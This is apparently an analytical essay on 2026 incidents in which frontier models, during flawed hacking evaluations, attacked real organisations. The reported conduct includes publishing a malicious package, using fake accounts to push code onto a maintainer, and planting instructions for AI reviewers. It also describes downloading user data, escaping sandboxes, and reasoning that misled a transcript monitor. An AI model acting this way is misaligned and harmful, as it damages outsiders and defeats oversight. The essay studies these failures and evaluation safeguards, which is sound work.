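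Woodward mainly objects to counting several break-ins as one incident because they share a root cause. Anthropic's notice supports him more strongly than he seems to have noticed. Anthropic states there that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, which is hard to reconcile with a single scenario having caused them all. Irregular's post discusses in detail only the scenario with the matching name. It doesn't explain the PyPI package or the scan of 9,000 targets, neither of which depended on that name.

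Woodward also objected to Irregular's assurance that it had no evidence that any customer's systems had been breached. Irregular's customers are the developers, and nobody had suggested that the models broke into the developers' systems. He said the assurance was probably true, but a hasty reader could take it to mean that nobody's data had leaked.

Some of the criticism goes too far. Woodward complained that Irregular had given three incompatible reasons for the name clash: human error, the obscurity of the domain, and the chance that a domain appears after the test is designed. The first two are compatible, since a careless check is most likely to miss an obscure website, and Irregular offered the third only as a general lesson. The Record reported that Irregular did not say in its post whether its victims had been notified, but it does so twice, at least in the post as it now reads. The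 Record also saw a possible contradiction in Irregular promising more manual review after calling it insufficient. Irregular's position was that manual review is necessary but not enough on its own, which is reasonable.

Irregular defended itself mainly by saying the fault was hard to see. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in the run and often after hundreds of turns. Hacking tests are meant to produce suspicious activity, so ordinary monitoring tools raise alarms over intended behaviour. As the earlier calculation showed, random sampling of transcripts would very likely miss a fault that rare.

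This defence applies to the break-ins but not to the open connection, which Irregular could have tested beforehand. Anthropic wrote that careful checks of every internet path could have prevented the incidents, and it accepted that both companies had failed to make them. The break-ins were also not so hard to find once somebody looked for the right thing. Anthropic found three incidents among 141,006 runs in two days, after the earliest had gone unnoticed since April. Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, thought Irregular should have solved the monitoring problem before it began selling tests.

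Irregular also defended its timing, explaining in the post's opening summary that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers" out of respect for their own processes. A contractor may have good reasons to let its customers speak first, and a wait of about two weeks after Anthropic's notice is not outrageous. But Google had not commented publicly when the post appeared and would not do so for another month. Later in the post, Irregular wrote, accurately, that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures. A reader who relied on the summary would have concluded that no developer was involved beyond those that had already commented.

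Irregular promised to follow the post with an open white paper on how to run such tests securely, including when a test should have internet access. OpenAI had already announced on 4 August that it would take part. Irregular gave no publication date, and the paper does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. Bloomberg noted in November that Lahav had disclosed few technical details. The 11,000-word essay he published in August was about the future of AI security instead.

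### UK AISI's report on its own tests

UK AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose in its own July incident, described earlier, and its reporting was very different from Irregular's. Its report, published on 4 August, lists 19 separate actions across 122 runs. Mythos 5, which was used in 43 of the runs, took 17 of the actions. GPT-5.6 Sol, used in 35, took the other two in a single run.

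In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It used several invented online identities to press a maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. The model also left public messages for other agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's model had left exposed and placed attack material on a server it had made reachable from the internet, but the setup did not work.

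The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. UK AISI admitted that it had detected the activity only after the fact, through general security monitoring, and that it had not reconsidered the risks of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It found that the activity had caused no real-world harm, although in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

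UK AISI grouped its events much as Irregular did. It wrote that the 19 cases were "not separate incidents", since most came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. It also published the count, the number of runs and the models, so its readers, unlike Irregular's, can group the events differently if they disagree.

The table compares the first public account from each party. For OpenAI it covers only the incident in Irregular's tests.

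| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google | Irregular | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First account | 30 July | 4 August | 5 August | 18 September, after a press report | Mid-August | 4 August |
| Number | 3 incidents in 6 runs | No total; one website described | One break-in | 3 incidents | No total | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| Date of events | From April | Not given | Not given | May | Not given | 25–28 July |
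| Models named | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unnamed research model | None | None | Gemini, version not given | None | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Stated cause | Misunderstanding with Irregular left the connection open | Misconfigured test environment | Misconfiguration by Irregular | Misconfiguration by Irregular | Unintended internet access and a name clash | Deliberate internet access, unclear limits, and faulty prompts in some runs |
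| Effect on outsiders | Stolen credentials, access to a live database, malicious package run on 15 systems | One website exploited | Vulnerability exploited at one company | Access to three companies' systems; no harm, according to Google | Stolen credentials and access to a live database | Limited effects; no real-world harm found |
| Notified | Irregular, PyPI and two of the three organisations | "Affected third parties" | Not given | The three companies and unspecified authorities | Affected parties and the developers | GitHub, users the model had contacted, and others affected |
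| Promised follow-up | Review by METR | Review of its approach to outside testing | Full retrospective | None reported | Continuing audit and a white paper | Review by METR and an audit of past tests |

UK AISI's report had a better reception than Irregular's. The security expert Bruce Schneier praised its lessons for the future in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But Out-Law, a legal news service, mentions commentators who wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful models. Out-Law also says that UK AISI's accompanying 35-page technical report discusses five possible contributing factors.

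The comparison isn't entirely fair to Irregular, because UK AISI was reporting on its own tests and had no paying customers whose announcements it had to wait for. UK AISI told OpenAI about the two GPT-5.6 Sol actions on 3 August, one day before publishing. But commercial confidentiality can't explain why Irregular gave no dates, since a date for the fault and a total number of runs would not have identified any customer.

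UK AISI also reported on its promises in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026). It said it had paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident and had since tightened internet controls, introduced monitoring during runs and reassessed the design of its tests. It said it could now resume most of the paused tests.

### Which safety claims rested on the faulty tests

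None of the parties has published a list of the results that came from the faulty environment. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a column in the cybersecurity trade publication SC Media, identifies this as a gap in testing contracts. It argues that when an evaluator discovers a faulty setup months later, the customer needs to know which of its runs used that setup. Readers of system cards need the same information.

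The faulty evaluations may have been a test suite called CyScenarioBench. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes it as the company's own set of multi-stage hacking scenarios, and Irregular used it to assess an earlier Meta model. In its August post, Irregular places the fault in one of its most sophisticated sets of evaluations, which also measures multi-stage attacks. The descriptions match well, but neither Irregular nor any developer has said they refer to the same suite.

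If they do, the fault could affect the system card for Claude Opus 5, where Anthropic lists CyScenarioBench as one of five tests of hacking ability. Anthropic claims in the card that the model's cyber capabilities are generally stronger than those of Opus 4.8 (quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*). That claim draws on several tests, so a fault in one would not necessarily overturn it. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which model was involved in the incident, or whether any of Irregular's tests for the GPT-5.6 system card used the faulty environment.

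The break-ins can hardly have changed average scores. If they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, scoring all of them wrongly would shift an average success rate by less than 0.01 percentage points. Two other effects could be larger. Models may have used the open internet connection to look up tools or answers without attacking anyone, which would raise their scores. In two of Anthropic's incidents, the model turned to the internet after failing to reach its simulated target. If the target was unreachable, the task was broken and other models' scores on it may be too low. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular has said whether the targets worked.

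These incidents could undermine claims about how a model behaves more than claims about what it can do. In four runs, Opus 4.7 continued to attack a system after recognising it as real. Anyone relying on Anthropic's description of that model's behaviour would want to know this, just as anyone relying on its description of Mythos 5's behaviour would want to know about the malicious package.

It is unclear whether Anthropic has amended the system cards for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5. Anthropic announced no amendments in its July notice. The notice mentions the Mythos 5 card only to name two benchmarks in it, CyberGym and ExploitBench, and does not connect either with the incidents. Opus 4.6 is not among the models in the notice, and Anthropic had published its card by early March, before the earliest incident. Tests for that card could still have used the same open environment.

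Anthropic has a way to make such amendments. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 opens with a dated change log. In an entry for 2 September 2025, Anthropic says it fixed incorrect numbers for one evaluation and points to a footnote on the change. It had already published the correct numbers on 5 August, in an addendum for a later model, but the original card remained wrong for another four weeks.

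## Why did Anthropic change its explanation six weeks later?

In July, Anthropic concluded that its models had attacked real organisations because they believed the systems were simulated, relying largely on the models' repeated written statements to that effect. It withdrew that explanation on 9 September, after its researchers had tested whether the models' stated beliefs followed the evidence and whether those beliefs governed what the models did. For Mythos 5, the answer to both was mostly no. Anthropic now named two faults in the models, biased reasoning (reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (pursuing a task even when that could do harm). It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

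UK AISI had been more careful about the same model in August. The institute said it was uncertain how far Mythos 5 had recognised that it was acting against real people, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog.

### What changed between July and September

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic blamed both its operational security and the models. It was more tentative about the models, saying they "may have" interpreted the evidence so as to keep believing they were in a simulation. It also stressed that the false assurance about internet access and the clash of names had contributed.

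| | 30 July | 31 August | 9 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Runs | 6 | Not given | 7 |
| Earliest incident | April 2026 | Not given | January 2026 |
| Records searched for incidents | 141,006 runs | Not given | About 481 million transcripts |
| Harm | Stolen credentials, access to a live database, malicious package run on 15 systems | Unauthorised access to real systems | As in July, plus bulk download of user data, a deleted account and a fourth intrusion |
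| What the models believed | That the real systems were part of the exercise | Open question | Stated beliefs ran against the evidence and, for Mythos 5, were perhaps not genuine |
| Explanation | Closer to an operational failure | Operational failure and two faults in the models | Two faults in the models, exposed by an operational failure |

The July notice understated the damage Opus 4.7 did. According to the September assessment, in the most aggressive of the four runs the model also downloaded every user's email address, pulled users' chat histories and deleted a user account. The model lost access only when the company's system stopped responding.

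In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. It tried to give up seven more times, but it also looked for other routes to the target, found a way onto the internet and broke into a third party's machine with a password it discovered there. It then collected more credentials, changed the system's settings and read one person's private information. The run ended only when its token budget ran out.

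Anthropic published the system card for Opus 4.6 after the January incident but before anyone had noticed it. The July notice dated the earliest incident to April, so it gave readers no reason to question that card.

### How the first search missed an incident

In July, Anthropic had an AI agent search the records because there were so many and the company wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found the gap in August while assembling a complete set of transcripts for METR's independent review, before METR had examined any of them. In its 31 August post, Anthropic still mentioned only three incidents, and it has not said on what day it identified the fourth.

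Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including tests unrelated to hacking, training environments and the logs of subordinate agents. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity, but it does not rule out milder ones.

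Finding the four again is only a modest test of the search. A method that catches just half of such incidents would still catch all four with probability

(1/2)^4 = 1/16,

assuming that each has the same independent chance of detection. The search was much broader than July's, but four known cases are too few to show that it misses almost nothing.

### Testing what the models said they believed

The PyPI run, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package, lasted about 1,880 actions. Anthropic showed the outputs from the model's tools to fresh copies of Mythos 5, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It attributed the outputs to the simulation in 72% of cases and ignored the question in 27%.

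This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The fresh copies lacked the prompt, and a tester's assurance that a network is closed is some reason to discount signs to the contrary. But enough of those signs should outweigh the assurance. Suppose the assurance justifies odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each independent sign of a real system doubles the odds of a real system. After seven signs, the odds favour a real system by 128 to 99. Mythos 5 saw far more than seven, although they were not all independent, since a good enough replica of the internet would produce many of them together.

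Anthropic cut the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. This avoids the difficulty because the model that answers has the same context as the original. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. Part of the decline followed a compaction, in which software replaces the older part of a long run with a summary, so some of the model's doubts may have been lost from its context. Even so, the early answers are hard to reconcile with a sincere and settled belief that it was in a simulation.

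The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and 27% of answers that Anthropic had told it were private notes. When it admitted that harm was possible, researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it took back the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

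### Changing the evidence

If a false belief had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have weakened the attack. Anthropic tested this by resampling. It returned to a chosen point in the transcript, edited what the model saw there, and let the model continue while another Claude model simulated the outside systems' replies.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan, adding evidence of a real system raised the share of its reasoning that mentioned a possibly real target from about 11% to 88%. But its actions hardly changed. It reached outside the test environment in about 45% of continuations, whether the added evidence pointed to a real system, a fake one or neither. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when a line explicitly said that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22%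 of continuations.

So belief did matter, but the model stopped only when it was nearly certain, and it attacked with much less certainty. Habit within the run seems to have mattered too. Mythos 5 never stopped without a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. When the reminder came immediately before the decision, the model stopped at once in 90% of continuations, but that fell to 40% when three turns of its own activity came between the reminder and the decision.

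The research model looked better than Mythos 5 but worse than it had in July. Its target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, which explains why the model could not reach it in this case, a question the July notice left open. The model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a sealed replica. Fresh copies of the model read 66% of the evidence from that stretch as signs of a real system, compared with 31% in the original run. Replays of the same stretch ended in the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

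In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because this model, the most recent of the three, had stopped once it recognised a real company. When researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. It might still have stopped later. It would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time if every stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, but it might never stop if its decisions were strongly correlated. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. In either case, a single run was poor evidence that newer models behave better.

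Opus 4.7 instead wrongly assumed, without checking, that it had permission. When asked during the attack, it said the company was real in 89% of answers, but it also claimed to have authorisation in 75%. It typically guessed that the organisers had made an arrangement with the company. When researchers asked who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. A domain record showing an established business made little difference. The model acted against the site in 67% of continuations with the record and 69% without it. A banner forbidding access cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model read information but altered nothing. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

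### Looking inside the models

Anthropic also examined activations, the internal numerical states a model computes as it reads and writes. One tool briefly describes an activation in ordinary language. In the PyPI run, 234 actions came with explicit references to a simulation. For 44 of them (19%), the tool described a real environment, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt. A second tool scores how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. It found signals for words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, against 8.2% in comparable text.

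These figures are suggestive at best. The first tool can invent things, and the second only scores single words. Anthropic also looked for signs of rationalisation in answers where Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless, and found a stable signal in 103 of 2,430 (4%). In those answers the model was writing out an argument for continuing, so a description such as "building a justification" might only restate the text.

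Anthropic most trusts the written reasoning and the answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is slightly awkward, since relying too much on written reasoning led to the mistake in July. The altered transcripts seem to be better evidence, because they do not require the model to know or report its own motives. But each continuation starts from a transcript that already contains bad behaviour, and language models graded most of the results. Anthropic's staff could not check every grade by hand, so they trust differences between conditions more than any single rate. Some of its researchers also disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

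### How an evaluator's mistake can hide a fault in the model

Irregular's open connection was a real cause of the four incidents, so it was tempting to treat it as the whole explanation. Anthropic still maintains that none of them would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But an open connection causes harm only if a model uses it to attack someone. An investigator who stops at the first real cause will fix the network but not the model, and the developer's claims about the model's behaviour will go uncorrected.

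Anthropic investigated further and found that one of its own training decisions had probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first included training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made success impossible. The second left them out, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. Anthropic chose the second version, which staff found much more usable, although it scored slightly worse on alignment tests. It now calls removing those tasks a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with a broader set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, against about 4.1 for the released model. However, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, and network logs would not have revealed the role of the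 missing tasks.

The mistake can also mislead the software that watches for misbehaviour. Anthropic tested the PyPI run with one of its existing monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning would not help in every case. The monitor caught the research model's incident only because the model wrote about the harm it had done. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in all three incidents that Anthropic studied closely.

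### Does behaviour in a broken test count as evidence?

In July, Anthropic defended models that had been told they were offline. One can extend that defence to argue that the incidents reveal very little beyond how models act when testers mislead them. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag, and some of the models had no honest way to succeed.

Two of the four cases support this argument. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit and could not. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working command for ending an impossible task, the model used it every time within four turns of losing its target. A better exercise would probably have prevented both incidents, even with the connection open.

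The argument explains the behavior of Mythos 5 much less well, since that model kept to its plan when the evidence changed. It also cannot explain why models differ so much under the same conditions. To compare models, Anthropic built a simulated hacking task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and had an automated tester run models through it 150 times. Anthropic counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. It also used a separate set of ordinary software tasks to measure how often models tried to cross the boundary of their test environment, or sandbox.

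| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking task | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5. But they did no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 in the hacking task, so the difference seems to reflect one unusually bad model more than steady progress. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its released models in every replication, but in its own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often. In a third scenario, modelled on the Hugging Face breach, none of the released models attacked. Several older models also did worse than Mythos 5 on a separate test of biased reasoning. The evidence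 that Mythos 5 is reckless in hacking tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reasons with more bias than its predecessors.

The absolute rates deserve even more caution. The automated tester actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often impossible tasks with unclear limits arise in ordinary use. In every harmful run, the model correctly regarded the situation as fake in some way, so the 82% arguably measures what Mythos 5 does in situations it takes for simulations. The figure is still relevant to real use, because the original incident shows that the model can mistake a real situation for a simulation.

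Evaluators can also make the next broken test easier to interpret. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If the network is open after all, the claim is false and gives the model an excuse for using it, while the instruction still applies. Evaluators should also confirm beforehand that the task has a solution.

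### What UK AISI and Anthropic concluded in October

UK AISI's own incident provided a second example of Mythos 5's behaviour, this time without the accidental connection. On 23 October, the institute and Anthropic published separate analyses of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI (2026) focused on the most severe case, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a GitHub project.

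The institute rebuilt the exercise as a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its human targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the model never offered a faulty argument that its targets were real.

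Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the original run from one moment, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged the case about as serious as the PyPI incident, but thought the model had strayed somewhat less from its task because it tried permitted methods first. In five of the eight other runs, the model expected an AI system to review its code and tried to plant instructions for the reviewer.

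Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have helped newer models behave better. But according to XenoSpectrum, UK AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. Both explanations could be true, and a replication that models can identify as a simulation is a poor way to distinguish between them.

UK AISI's findings are also in tension with Anthropic's from September. In the PyPI replays, an unambiguous statement that the host was real stopped the upload by the original route. According to The Indian Express, UK AISI repeatedly edited the model's summary of its earlier actions to state that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but the rate of attack did not fall. The placement of the warning may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement directly before the decision, where its reminders had also worked best,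 while UK AISI put the fact into a summary of work already under way. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation across both exercises.

UK AISI's faulty prompts put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, and Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of its 10 runs with these prompts, XenoSpectrum reports. The argument that the setup was broken therefore has some force here too. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. They found similar problems in models from other developers, so their advice also applies beyond Mythos 5.

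### METR's investigation

METR's review is important because Anthropic and UK AISI both had a stake in the incidents they were examining. By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement giving METR access to employees, who may share confidential information with it, and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR is to examine all four incidents, including the one with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has assessed only briefly. Anthropic also published the transcript of the PyPI run, so other researchers can check its interpretation of the most serious case without waiting for METR.

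The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. If it began around the date of the post, the initial period ended in early November. In late October, XenoSpectrum described an independent review by METR as still to come. It is unclear whether METR has published its findings since.

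## Who answers for an evaluator's error, and what has it cost so far?

Faults in Anthropic's models partly explain the attacks, but the models reached strangers' systems only because the test was also faulty. Someone should answer for the test by explaining the error, correcting it and bearing some consequence. One can argue that this falls to the developer because it published the safety claims, to the evaluator because testing is its trade, or to both because they misunderstood each other. The 2026 case suggests that the developer answers for what it published and the evaluator for how it built and ran the test. Shared responsibility is a fair description of the causes, but it doesn't settle which company should have checked what.

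### Why the developer answers

A developer chooses the evaluator, decides whether to cite its results and publishes the safety claim under its own name. Readers of a system card have no contract with an evaluator such as Irregular and usually can't inspect its work, so they can only hold the developer responsible for the claim.

Anthropic could also have checked, since it had the transcripts and its staff found three incidents within two days of starting to look. In August, Anthropic admitted that a company-wide security effort it had begun in April missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

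A programmer makes the same argument from experience in Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies*. The programmer's coding agent uploaded code without asking, then did it again after the programmer wrote a rule against it. The programmer took the blame for giving the agent the ability to upload code and relying only on a written rule to stop it. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic did not know the internet connection was open. But it has conceded that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

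The argument is weaker for developers that could not see the records. OpenAI, Meta and Google learned of the fault from Irregular. According to Globes' Hebrew edition, Irregular's investigators had logs and transcripts of the models' reasoning, and lawyers on all sides had to work out whether Irregular could legally share them. So a developer's ability to check may depend on the contract it signed beforehand, though it can still decline to cite a test whose records it has no right to see.

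### Why the evaluator answers

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, accepted part of this in an interview for Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm*. He described "one failure on our end", a configuration error in an environment that Irregular used across many tests. Models from four developers went through the same opening, so Irregular almost certainly caused it. Only Irregular could see all four customers' tests and recognise the common fault.

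Irregular's main excuse is that it typically has only 48 to 72 hours for a round of tests. It doesn't say who sets that schedule, although developers control access to unreleased models. So short a deadline could well explain a careless check of an invented company name, or transcripts that nobody read. It is a poor explanation for the open connection, which affected tests from January to at least May, across several deadlines. Lahav told Bloomberg that the fix was "actually very straightforward" and took less than a day. If a schedule leaves no time to confirm that the network is closed, the evaluator should refuse the schedule or tell the customer that nobody has checked.

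Omer Nevo, Irregular's chief technology officer, offered a different defence. He told Globes that the malicious PyPI package resulted partly from instructions that Anthropic had given the model and Irregular could not see. He called the incident a combination of the two companies' environments. His defence has some merit, since Anthropic's prompt set no limits on which systems the model could attack. The prompt helps to explain why a model attacked real systems, but not why it could reach them. Its assurance that there was no internet access matched what Irregular had intended, by Lahav's account, and was false only because Irregular's settings were wrong. OpenAI's models had received the same assurance.

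### What the companies share

When Axios corrected its story about the incidents, its editor's note attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. That is weak evidence that both companies caused it, because Axios was changing its story to match Anthropic's own account. Lahav later told Bloomberg that there was a misunderstanding "due to an error" in how the isolation was set up, which instead makes the misunderstanding a result of Irregular's mistake. Neither company has published the test specification or the contract, either of which might show who was responsible.

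There is better evidence that both companies failed to catch the fault. Anthropic wrote that either company could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that live monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner. Each company may have assumed the other was doing these checks. The table groups the failures by who controlled them.

| What went wrong | Who controlled it | Who else could have noticed |
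|---|---|---|
| The network was open | Irregular | The developers, by asking for proof that it was closed |
| An invented name matched a real domain | Irregular | Developers with access to the transcripts |
| Anthropic's prompt set no limits on targets | Anthropic | Irregular, if it had seen the whole prompt |
| Nobody monitored the runs closely enough | Irregular and Anthropic | Nobody |
| Safety claims may rest on faulty runs | The developer | Irregular, which can tell which runs used the faulty environment |

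Responsibility was much easier to assign in UK AISI's July incident because the institute itself controlled the prompt, the network and the monitoring. It published its account a week after stopping the runs, without first having to establish who had made each mistake.

### The problem of many hands

We normally blame people for a harm if they helped cause it and were at fault, for example through carelessness. When many people build a system together, it may be hard to find anyone who clearly meets both conditions, so nobody may answer for a serious harm. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The accidents had multiple causes, including software errors and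 inadequate testing.

Nissenbaum described three other barriers to accountability: accepting bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. Nevo came close to the first when he told Globes that the field was new and ill-defined and that "mistakes happen". Containing a very capable model may be a new and ill-defined problem, but engineers have known for decades how to test whether a machine can reach the internet.

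A. Feder Cooper, Emanuel Moss, Benjamin Laufer and Nissenbaum returned to the four barriers in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). They argue that machine learning worsens the problem of many hands because different organisations often supply the data, the models and the tools. They also treat accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain its conduct to another that can judge it and impose consequences.

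In the 2026 case, Irregular has to explain itself to the developers that pay it, and they can hire another evaluator. The developers explain themselves to the public, but largely on terms they choose. The owners of the attacked systems had no relationship with Irregular or Anthropic until a model broke in. A contract that divides every check between the two companies would make it clearer who failed, but it would give those owners no say in what happens next.

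Having more parties involved doesn't reduce the responsibility of any one of them. Irregular should have closed the network even if Anthropic was going to check it, and a promise from Irregular that the network was isolated would not have excused Anthropic from asking for proof.

### What a blameless postmortem leaves open

Anthropic declined to apportion blame. It wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with "a blameless postmortem culture". A postmortem is a written analysis of a failure. In a blameless one, the writers assume that the people involved acted in good faith on what they knew, and look for the conditions that led to the mistake. Software companies took the practice from aviation and medicine, and Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) did much to spread it.

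The practice makes people more candid, because engineers who expect punishment have a reason to leave out what they did. Anthropic's notice partly supports this, since the company listed checks it had failed to make. Its promise also had a practical advantage, because without it, both companies might have put off repairs until they knew their share of the blame.

But "as if" leaves the actual responsibility open. Anthropic promised to repair its testing process, but that promise doesn't establish whether it owes the victims anything or must revise its earlier safety claims. Blameless postmortems were also designed to protect employees from their own employer. A company that sells tests or models has a much weaker claim to that protection, because it earns money from the work and can decide how much to spend checking it.

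A blameless review can still be specific. Under Google's handbook, every follow-up action should have an owner, but Irregular listed no owners in its August post. Candour is also harder between companies than within one. The lawyers who had to approve sharing the logs were presumably thinking about possible claims from the owners of the attacked systems.

### Lost testing time and new conditions

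The best-documented consequence is lost testing time. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and had resumed outside ones by 31 August, so the pause in outside testing lasted at most 39 days. It covered every outside cybersecurity test of Anthropic's unreleased models, including tests by evaluators uninvolved in the fault. According to OpenAI, Irregular paused its affected evaluations. None of these companies has said how much money the delay cost.

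Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- **Isolation.** By default, the test runs in a hardened sandbox that can connect only to the model itself, and the evaluator verifies this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted scope.
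- **Validation.** Before the real test, the model itself looks for weaknesses in the sandbox and then tries to break out. People supervise it closely, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The evaluator also confirms that the task has a solution.
- **Explicit scope.** Every prompt states the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries.
- **Live monitoring.** A monitor that knows the scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes beyond the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

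These practices would probably have prevented the Irregular incidents, but they take time. Anthropic recommends testing the sandbox at length before an evaluation begins, which is hard to do in a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, and it does not promise evaluators longer schedules. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. It has reason to, because a search of its own recent tests found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had taken advantage of, although none of these cases compromised an outside system.

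OpenAI's promised review of outside testing was also meant to cover how the company identifies risky evaluations and sets rules for isolation, credentials, monitoring and stopping a run. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published the outcome.

### The missing commercial cost

Irregular's reputation suffered among the security experts who criticised its August post. Other experts told CNBC that some of the coverage was too dramatic, though they said monitoring could have caught the open connection, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*.

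There is no public evidence that Irregular lost a contract. Nevo told Globes that no client had left, that relationships had grown stronger and that more people were applying for jobs. He has an obvious interest in saying this, but OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly confirmed that they still work with Irregular. Meta and Google do not appear to have said whether they do.

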